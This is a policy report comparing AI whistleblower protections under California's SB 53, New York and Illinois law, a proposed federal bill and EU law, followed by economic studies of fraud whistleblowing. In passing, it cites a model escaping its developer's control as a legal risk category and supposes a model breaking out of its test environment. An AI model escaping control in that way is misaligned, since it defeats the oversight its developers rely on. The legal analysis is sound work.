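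The trade secrets argument is weaker than it looks. None of these drafts protected employees who went to the press. The final law exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records act, and the Attorney General must consider trade secrets before passing the reports to other officials. A contractor's report to the Attorney General would be no more likely to reach a competitor than an employee's. Gandhi's concern about unfair reports is more reasonable, since more people could make them, but every draft required reasonable cause for a report.

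Companies and trade groups were more hostile to the whistleblower terms than in 2024. San Francisco Public Press obtained an archive of letters to legislative committees in which opponents strongly objected to the terms. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, and Wiener's staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet before the final votes. Anthropic supported the bill and had hired a lobbying firm in Sacramento. Wiener's spokesman said the company had given "technical assistance", but this doesn't show whether Anthropic asked for broader or narrower protection.

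Nobody has said publicly who wrote the September changes. The California Legislature does not publish that information, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld direct communications with Wiener's office under an exemption it was not required to use. Wiener said he could not recall the details. His spokesperson, asked which organisations had taken part, replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Gandhi's account and the committee's explanation make it very likely that industry pressure caused the narrowing, but neither identifies a company or trade group that requested it.

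### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of late January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one.

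A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of these:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
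- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The definition therefore excludes some very large dangers. The Institute for Law & AI reads it as excluding any cyberattack that a person directs, whereas the July draft included models that only assisted in one. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

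Large developers must provide a channel through which covered employees can anonymously report these dangers or breaches of SB 53. They must give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Every frontier developer also has to tell covered employees about their rights, by displaying a notice at work or sending one every year.

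These rules fill some of the gaps in companies' voluntary policies. A manager cannot lawfully keep every report from the board, and someone who hears nothing for months can cite a legal duty. But an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, while protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. The institute points out that an employee with an honest but poorly founded concern could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. The law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

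### Does the law protect a warning before harm occurs?

A San Francisco Public Press table comparing SB 53 with other laws marked reports made before harm occurs as "not protected", though the accompanying article made an exception for predictions of a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that safety staff can report catastrophic risks in advance and that every employee can report a breach of SB 53.

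The statute supports the institute. In the whistleblower provisions, the term "critical safety incident" defines which employees have the additional protection, and a different clause sets out what they may report. That clause covers information that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a risk exists before anyone is hurt. A safety tester who found that an unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon could report it immediately. The newspaper mistook the law's four types of critical safety incident, most of which do require that harm has already happened, for a list of what people may report. Wiener correctly told the newspaper that protection would apply "before or after" harm, provided the danger is catastrophic.

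Rosenberg said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. SB 53 requires reasonable cause, not proof, and California's general whistleblower statute uses the same standard. Her objection still matters in practice, because an employee has to judge whether a new kind of accident could hurt more than 50 people. SB 53 would not protect a security engineer who warned that stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would lead to ten deaths, unless the company had also violated a law.

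Employees outside safety roles are also protected, although the newspaper wrote that the law covers only those in safety roles. SB 53 expressly preserves every employee's right to report violations of law under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute. It also creates new violations to report, because large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Before SB 53, a company that skipped a promised test might only have broken its own promise. Now a recruiter or an accountant who learned of this could report it to a government agency with legal protection.

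The newspaper is right that contractors have no clear protection. The institute thinks a court might treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Koch and Abra Ganz, a researcher on AI risk, add that non-disclosure agreements can still stop an outside evaluator from warning a regulator about a danger the developer has chosen to ignore. They regard evaluators as the people best placed to oversee models.

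The law would therefore give little protection to Ruth, the invented contractor whose test result changed before publication. SB 53 might not protect her even if she were a permanent member of the safety team, because a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks does not necessarily pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. She would have a better case if she reported the published figure and it gave a false account of how a large developer had followed its safety framework.

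The breadth of "covered employee" is uncertain too. The institute notes that critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property, so the term could include anyone who works on information security. A court could instead limit it to the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed would probably have qualified because they belonged to its safety team, but SB 53 would not have covered anything they told METR.

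### Penalties and enforcement

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer publishes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The law's whistleblower section sets no fine for retaliation. Under section 1102.5, the Labor Commissioner can impose the usual penalty of $10,000, which is about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

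Wiener's first draft of SB 1047 proposed a much larger penalty. The Attorney General could have sought up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation of the bill's main chapter, which included the ban on retaliation. For a model that cost $100 million before labour, the maximum would have been $10 million.

Lawsuits are a more serious deterrent than the current fine. Once an employee has shown that a protected report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This would help employees in disputes where the employer holds most of the records. A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider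 whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

It is less clear what a successful employee would receive. The institute expects damages to be available, but Luskin points out that SB 53 lists only attorney's fees and court orders, not back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. She also notes that it permits agreements requiring private arbitration. In her view, California employees may do better with an older, judge-made claim against dismissals that violate public policy. SB 53 allows them to combine its remedies with those in other state laws.

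The state also needs staff who can understand the reports it receives. California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that SB 53 would cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year afterwards, mainly for eight staff. It said it could not do the work without new funding. According to Ganz and Koch, the Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert.

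They also report that all respondents to an AIWI survey of staff at leading AI companies had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The result is hard to interpret without the number of respondents. If 90 per cent of all staff felt this way, a random sample of ten would be unanimous about a third of the time. Still, an employee who expects officials to misunderstand a report has little reason to risk a career by making one.

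### New York and Illinois

According to Bennett, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had whistleblower terms that covered employees and contractors and set a penalty of $10,000 for each violation. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the bill into line with California's SB 53. Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The sponsors resisted, and the Act she signed in December 2025 kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability, according to San Francisco Public Press.

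New York's legislators dropped special terms for AI workers, so whistleblowers there now rely on the state's existing labour law. That law protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the Institute for Law & AI, it also covers contractors and applies when the danger is to a single person. AI workers in New York therefore have wider protection than safety staff in California, but fewer people benefit because most of the leading American AI companies are in California.

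Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California considered this idea but dropped it. An auditor can find a broken promise without any employee having to risk a job, but an employee may notice a danger on the day it appears rather than at the next annual audit. Auditors would also need the freedom to tell the state when a client ignores a serious finding, a protection that California removed from its bill.

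All three laws face a federal threat. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. New York's whistleblower protection may be safer than California's because it is part of a general labour law.

### Use of the new channels

The number of people who have used SB 53's protections is not yet known. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals of reports from covered employees. The law does not require figures on retaliation or on what companies did about the dangers employees reported.

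The totals will also leave out much of the law's use, because they will include only covered employees' reports that the Attorney General has reviewed. They will not count warnings sent only to a federal agency or reports that other employees make under section 1102.5. Companies must share internal reports with their directors but do not have to publish how many they receive.

A low first total would be hard to interpret, because staff may be raising concerns internally and getting good answers, or they may not know whether they are covered. Support organisations could help distinguish these explanations by publishing how many California AI employees asked them about SB 53 and how many of those then decided not to report.

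## Whistleblower protection in Congress and the European Union

SB 53 protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from a small group of safety staff. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend that protection to almost anyone an AI company pays, in every state. The European Union's general whistleblower law covers its AI Act but protects only reports of suspected breaches. However, the AI Act regulates far more of what AI companies do than any American law does.

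### What the federal bill would protect

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. Congress has often protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives nuclear energy and airlines as earlier examples.

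The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An AI violation is either an AI-related breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

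The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have applied it for decades. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect the phrase to exclude highly speculative fears. An engineer who says that AI may one day escape human control would probably not qualify for protection, but one who has watched a particular model break out of its test environment might.

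The bill's wording about a failure to respond is new to federal whistleblower law, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a legal analysis for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), they argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The first point is a little overstated, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But the wording also creates a timing problem that may be worse. When an employee first tells a manager about a new danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so a literal reading of the bill might leave that first warning unprotected.

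The bill covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. They can report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. Ruth, the invented contractor, would be covered if the AI company paid her directly. If an agency paid her, the AI company might argue that it was not her employer.

The bill does not protect disclosures to the press or to private evaluators. It would not clearly have helped the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed over their contacts with outside groups, and it would not have freed Daniel Kokotajlo to criticise OpenAI in public.

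### Remedies and forced arbitration

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

Companies could not use a contract to take these rights away. In particular, they could not make an employee go through private arbitration before seeking relief, and they could not rely on a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report.

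Employees may have much less time to act under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act than its supporters suggest. They must complain to the Labor Department before suing, and for that complaint the bill borrows the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days. Gitau and colleagues describe the limit for lawsuits, which is six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of important facts, whichever is later. National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says this limit would give whistleblowers ample time to find new work before starting a public case. Unless Congress clarifies the deadline for complaints, someone who spent four months looking for a job before calling a lawyer could lose the whole claim.

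### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 the Senate bill was still with the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, showed that one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. The bill had gained only one cosponsor since its introduction.

That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, also submitted nearly identical terms as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They mistakenly described the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement on the original bill, which had covered them from the start.

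A submitted amendment may not get a vote, and the Congressional Record prints such texts as amendments "intended to be proposed". In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill passed by the full House with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet voted. The House Armed Services Committee released a final version on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The Grassley–Coons terms will take effect only if that version contains them and becomes law.

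The Great American AI Act is a much broader bipartisan proposal with its own whistleblower provisions. It was still a draft in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues praised it more cautiously than the other two. Congress does not appear to have enacted it or the separate whistleblower bill since then.

### What the organisations contributed

OpenAI's exit agreements probably did more to bring about the bill than any support organisation did. Bullock and Arnold say the controversy over the agreements helped convince lawmakers that new legislation was necessary. When the bill was introduced, Senator Chuck Grassley's office cited his 2024 letter to OpenAI as background.

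Support organisations mostly got involved after the bill had been drafted. In June 2025, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, Psst and The Signals Network, wrote to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The letter showed Grassley that specialists supported his wording, but a year later almost no one on Cassidy's committee had cosponsored the bill.

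The National Whistleblower Center has done the most visible campaigning. It issued a statement on the day Grassley introduced the bill, and its campaign page explains the bill's terms and lets visitors send a letter to their senators. The page doesn't show how many people have done so. AIWI and CARMA send their readers to the same page, so the groups seem to be cooperating.

Testimony and private advice on drafting have left little public record. The advice that most clearly matches the bill's text came from a research group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), not a support organisation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommended protecting reports of dangers that break no law, preventing companies from using contracts to waive these protections, and creating a formal government channel for reports. The bill does the first two but not the third. Bullock and Arnold,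 who wrote the advice, date it to a few weeks before their June 2025 article on the bill, so Grassley's staff may already have finished most of the text. The staff could also have taken both ideas from older whistleblower laws.

The organisations have also defended existing state laws. In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups opposed federal preemption, in which Congress would override state AI laws. The groups argued that preemption would remove critical protections for AI whistleblowers. Obernolte sponsored the House whistleblower bill but also led the effort in 2025 to block state AI laws. If Congress overrode those laws before passing the bill, safety staff in California could lose their current protection and have no federal protection to replace it.

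### AIWI's advice beside the text

In July 2026, AIWI and CARMA published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues and a general guide for legislators by Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*. Both appeared more than a year after the bill and about a month after the defence amendment, so they cannot have shaped what those texts already contained. The table compares their main recommendations with the bill.

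| Recommendation, July 2026 | The Senate bill of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Protect reports of danger even if no law has been broken | Already there, but with the words about the company's response |
| Require a reasonable belief, not proof | Already there |
| Cover contractors and former employees | Already there |
| Forbid forced arbitration | Already there |
| Double back pay | Already there, but no mention of equity |
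| Cover outside evaluators and their staff | Missing |
| Forbid contracts that discourage reports | Missing; the bill only makes waivers unenforceable |
| Cover breaches of state AI laws | Missing |
| Presume retaliation if punishment follows within 90 days | Missing |
| Fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue | Missing |
| Protect workers whose visas depend on the employer | Missing |
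| Require agencies to have AI expertise and meet deadlines | Missing |

Congress had not visibly adopted any of the missing items by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues still listed outside testers, restrictive contracts and equity as gaps in the federal proposals. Congress had received the advice only weeks earlier, so these gaps do not show that it had rejected it. AIWI may also have given similar advice privately before July, but an outsider cannot credit it for that.

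The omission of evaluators is probably the most serious. A researcher at an organisation such as METR may test a model under an agreement between METR and the model's developer, without working for the developer. If the researcher found that the developer had published only the favourable results, the bill would not clearly stop the developer from retaliating. Gitau and colleagues report that under similar wording in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed company. Congress later corrected the wording.

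AIWI and CARMA propose protecting anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would also include unpaid testers, but the remedies would need to change, because double back pay would give nothing to a researcher whom the company never paid and who mainly wants access to the model restored.

They want Congress to copy an SEC rule on contracts. The SEC can punish a company for imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the agency, even if the company never enforces the agreement. In one case in the 2024 fiscal year, the penalty was $18 million. The federal bill would help an employee who is sued for breaking such an agreement, but it would do much less for one who stays silent because they believe the agreement binds them.

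Gitau and colleagues make a sound argument about equity but exaggerate the numbers. They cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. They imply that a remedy without equity would cover only 20 to 30 per cent of the harm. But if a court doubled only the cash part, the employee would receive 86 to 112 per cent of a year's total pay. The greater danger is that a company cancels shares an employee has built up over several years, or shares that have risen sharply in value. A sentence in the bill that named equity would cover both cases.

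Some of the proposals could make the bill harder to pass. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue could reach $50 million for a company with sales of $5 billion, a far better deterrent than California's $10,000. AIWI and CARMA also want prison terms of up to five years for managers who deliberately retaliate against someone who has reported a substantial and specific danger. Bullock and Arnold thought the bill had a good chance partly because it cost companies so little and had met no substantial opposition from them. Criminal penalties might well lead companies to oppose it.

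The two documents also conflict on whether to protect whistleblowers who go public. Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to protect them if official channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent danger. Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote that analysis, say that such protection has no precedent in the United States and that they "would not recommend it". AIWI's position is therefore unclear.

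The guide also recommends protecting "duty speech", concerns that people such as safety researchers raise as part of their normal job. But the analysis does not recommend that Congress add this protection to the bill.

### Trade secrets

OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to other whistleblower laws on trade-secret grounds, and the same objection applies to the federal bill. However, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial industry campaign against the bill by June 2025. LawAI takes the concern seriously because, if a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one employee who had access to them.

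Bullock and Arnold reply that the bill protects reports of danger only when they go to suitable officials or to people inside the company. This answers most of the objection, but the bill still lets people choose among all regulators and members of Congress, some of whom have no secure way to receive technical secrets. A single government office for AI reports, as LawAI suggests, would reduce that risk and make it clear to whistleblowers where to go.

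Trade-secret law also creates a problem for whistleblowers. Since 2016 federal law has given people immunity when they disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity. The federal bill does not extend the immunity to such reports, and it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. A company might therefore keep the employee but sue over the secrets, or argue that the report was not a lawful act.

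A lawyer could respond that an ignored danger is an "AI violation" under the bill, so reporting one should count as reporting a violation. Congress could remove the doubt by granting immunity for every protected report, as Ganz and Koch recommend in their guide. Until then, an employee would be safer describing the danger without technical details that would be valuable to a competitor.

### The European directive and the AI Act

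The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and member states had to write it into national law. It protects people who, through their work, learn of a breach of EU law in certain fields and report it. It covers employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who help them report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and may go to an authority without first telling their employer. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove it had another reason.

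As Ganz and Koch note, the Directive requires the authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The American bill does not require any agency to respond to reports. The Directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not postpone Article 87, but delaying the rules would reduce what people can report, because a company cannot breach a rule that does not yet apply. The rules for general-purpose models, which cover the leading AI developers, began to apply in August 2025.

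The Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers, opened its online reporting tool in November 2025. For more than eight months after that, insiders could report breaches of the AI Act anonymously, but Article 87 would not have protected them if their employer had identified them.

The evidence that AIWI influenced this tool is stronger than the evidence that it influenced the American bill. Its contact with the Commission went beyond its host's talks with officials. According to the biographies in the July guide, Ganz advised on setting up the channel, and Koch contributed expertise while officials were drafting its policy and communications. This suggests that the Commission wanted their help, but the biographies do not identify any feature that resulted from it. Koch and Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute have also written a guide to whistleblowing under the AI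 Act, which may help insiders understand a tool they would otherwise not use.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or what it did about them. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities regularly publish the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took. Such figures from the AI Office would be the first real evidence that insiders trust the channel.

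### One warning under five laws

Suppose Elena works on the safety team of a large AI developer. She finds that a model can help someone plan a terrorist attack with conventional explosives if they make a little effort to get round its safeguards. LawAI uses a similar case to show the limits of an early draft of SB 53. Elena's managers know about the result but decide to release the model anyway. Nobody has been hurt, and the company has broken no American law. Elena tells a government agency in confidence, and the company dismisses her.

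| Law | Does it protect Elena? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal law | Probably not | No federal statute covers AI dangers in general |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Probably | She reasonably believes the company has ignored a substantial and specific danger |
| California's SB 53 | No | Conventional explosives are not on its list of catastrophic risks |
| New York labour law | Yes, if she works there | It covers substantial and specific dangers to public safety |
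| EU law | Possibly, if she works there | It depends on whether the danger suggests a breach of the AI Act |

To be protected under current federal law, Elena would need to connect her warning to something else, such as a false statement to investors. She might also have a judge-made claim under state law, but LawAI points out that even a lawyer would struggle to predict the result.

The federal bill would give Elena a much better case. Her managers knew of the danger and chose to release the model, which looks like a failure to respond. The company would probably answer that it had added a filter or judged the risk to be small. Elena would only have to prove that she reasonably believed the response was inadequate, not that the filter was useless.

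SB 53 could protect the tester if the model instead gave expert-level help with a biological weapon and her report met the law's other tests. Her protection could therefore depend on which weapon a user asked about, even if her evidence of weak safeguards was the same.

New York's law does not depend on the kind of weapon. Employees are generally expected to try to alert their employer before going to a public body, but Elena's managers already knew. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but LawAI says Illinois also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith.

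In Europe, Elena's protection would depend largely on whether the danger involved a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including some serious threats to public safety. If Elena worked in Paris and had reasonable grounds to think that the release broke this duty, she could report it to the AI Office before anyone was harmed, and the Directive would protect her. She would probably have no protection if the company had complied with the Act and the model was still dangerous. An employee in San Francisco could use the same online tool, but would have little hope of enforcing a European right against an American employer.

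## Statistical studies and experiments on whistleblowing

Whistleblower laws for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Economists have studied older laws and reporting systems, mostly for fraud. Their work tests three beliefs that guide support organisations: that insiders notice what officials miss, that protection and rewards encourage insiders to speak up, and that speaking up inside a company is especially dangerous.

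### Who uncovers fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds drawn from lawsuits that shareholders brought against large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They excluded suits that courts had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. Almost all of the remaining companies settled without admitting anything. The researchers read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first brought it to light. For Enron, they credited reporters at The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press had called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already coming out when she spoke.

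In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators for 13 per cent each, auditors for about 10 per cent and the SEC for 7 per cent. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent.

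The study probably undercounts employees, because some of them may have secretly tipped off the reporters and regulators who got the credit. It also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that companies quietly stopped after an internal complaint. Even so, it supports the view that insiders matter. They come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it.

Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, a person who sues on the government's behalf can keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Such suits are much more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of those in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues tested whether heavier regulation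 or flatter management in healthcare could explain it. The proportion of frivolous suits was no higher for healthcare companies.

The researchers found no sign that legal protection alone had the same effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees who report fraud at listed companies, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 per cent. This is weak evidence that the protection failed. Auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 per cent in the same period, so employees' share could have fallen even if they exposed as many frauds as before. Employees exposed only 27 frauds in the whole study, so a few cases could have changed the result.

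### What companies learn from internal reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. Their data came from NAVEX, the largest provider of reporting hotlines, which Anthropic also uses. They found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them.

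*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. A company that used the system one standard deviation more than another, roughly the gap between an average company and a heavy user, had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

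The study is good evidence that a large number of reports is not in itself a bad sign. If more reports simply meant more problems, companies with more reports should also have had more lawsuits. The study is weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies that used their systems heavily were also more profitable and better governed, and good managers might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Stubben and Welch controlled for related differences between companies, but nobody can measure good management completely. NAVEX, which sells hotlines, also has an interest in the result.

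AIWI cites the study in its campaign for companies to publish their policies, but few of the reports in the study resemble a warning about AI. About 55 per cent concerned human-resources matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16 per cent business integrity, such as bribery or false records, and 8 per cent safety at work. The lower settlements may come largely from harassment complaints that managers dealt with early. An AI company could handle such complaints well and still ignore an engineer who thought a model was unsafe to release.

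### Rewards and the quality of reports

Critics of whistleblower rewards say the rewards attract weak claims and tempt employees to go to the government before giving their employer a chance to fix the problem. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested both objections with 5,138 suits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012.

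The researchers used three federal appeals court rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, that made these suits more lucrative. The 2002 ruling, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount the whistleblower had first claimed. Each ruling applied only to the lower courts in one region, so the researchers could compare the change in those courts with the change elsewhere. This is much closer to an experiment than comparing industries, because neither the whistleblowers nor the companies chose when the rewards would rise. The 1994 ruling provides the weakest evidence because the data begin that year. The comparison for that region relies mostly on the period after 2001, when another ruling made suits there less attractive again.

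Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 per cent more suits. Since the average court had fewer than three a year, that is about one extra suit every five years. The extra suits do not seem to have been weaker. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average suit, and the share of suits it joined and the share that were settled each rose by about 3 per cent. The rise in settlements would be unlikely if many of the extra suits had been bad claims, though the longer investigations could simply mean that the cases were more complicated.

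Dey and colleagues also found no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who told their employer first, and their estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Stubben and Welch, by contrast, found that accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced SEC rewards in 2010. The SEC may have drawn some of these complaints away, but the share would also fall if other complaints, such as those about harassment, became more common. The court rulings are therefore a better test of whether rewards reduce internal reporting.

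Very large rewards might still leave problems unfixed. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it. If the reward for reporting is too large, the manager keeps quiet and the defect remains. The model doesn't measure real behaviour, but AI companies already divide information between teams, and a threat of expensive reports would give them another reason to do so.

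### What whistleblowers lose and gain

Dey and colleagues used court papers to study 897 employees who had reported internally before suing. According to the employees, companies ignored the problem in 60 per cent of cases, tried to cover it up in 10 per cent and opened an investigation in 6 per cent. Companies fired 37 per cent of the employees, harassed 16 per cent and demoted 6 per cent. About a fifth said they had suffered no retaliation.

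These figures describe cases in which internal reporting failed. Employees whose companies investigated the complaint and stopped the fraud had little reason to sue, so they are not in the sample. The employees who sued also had a legal interest in describing their treatment as harsh.

Hotlines accounted for only 2 to 4 per cent of internal reports. They may have resolved other complaints before they became lawsuits. They may also have been out of order. Dey and colleagues cite 2020 research by Eugene Soltes, which found that a fifth of 250 companies had obstacles such as wrong telephone numbers or broken websites. A support organisation could check for such obstacles at AI companies by trying their hotlines.

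The longer-term losses were smaller than many accounts of whistleblowing suggest. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with co-workers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. One, five and ten years after the suit, the whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7.3 to 8.6 per cent) lower. They were no more likely to go bankrupt, and the researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces. In a smaller group of 89 people with online career profiles, the average person found a new job in about a year, and 52 per cent found one at least as good as the old one.

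Both results are probably too optimistic. The study had no salary data, so it used the median income of the neighbourhoods where people lived. This method detects a loss of income when somebody moves to a poorer area, but not when somebody stays in the same house on half the pay. People with successful careers may also be more likely to keep an online profile.

The study puts the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to replace $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. This is the product of an average 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and an average whistleblower's share of 20 per cent. More than four in five people would get nothing, and a few would get a great deal. Even successful whistleblowers waited four years on average. Grants for living expenses, such as those The Signals Network offers, would help during those years and would matter even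 more to an AI insider with no prospect of a reward.

### Does the threat of whistleblowing deter misconduct?

Support organisations could do much more good by discouraging wrongdoing than by helping to expose it case by case. But deterrence is hard to study because researchers have to estimate how much misconduct was prevented.

According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* examined 317 large listed companies whose employees complained of retaliation to OSHA, the Labor Department agency, between 2003 and 2010. For at least two years after the complaints, these companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies with no known complaint.

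A company may have been behaving unusually badly when its employee complained, in which case some improvement was likely anyway. Comparing it with similar companies reduces this problem but cannot remove it. *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, from the watchdog group POGO, also notes that the study left out whistleblowers who did not complain to OSHA. Some of the comparison companies probably had such whistleblowers, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

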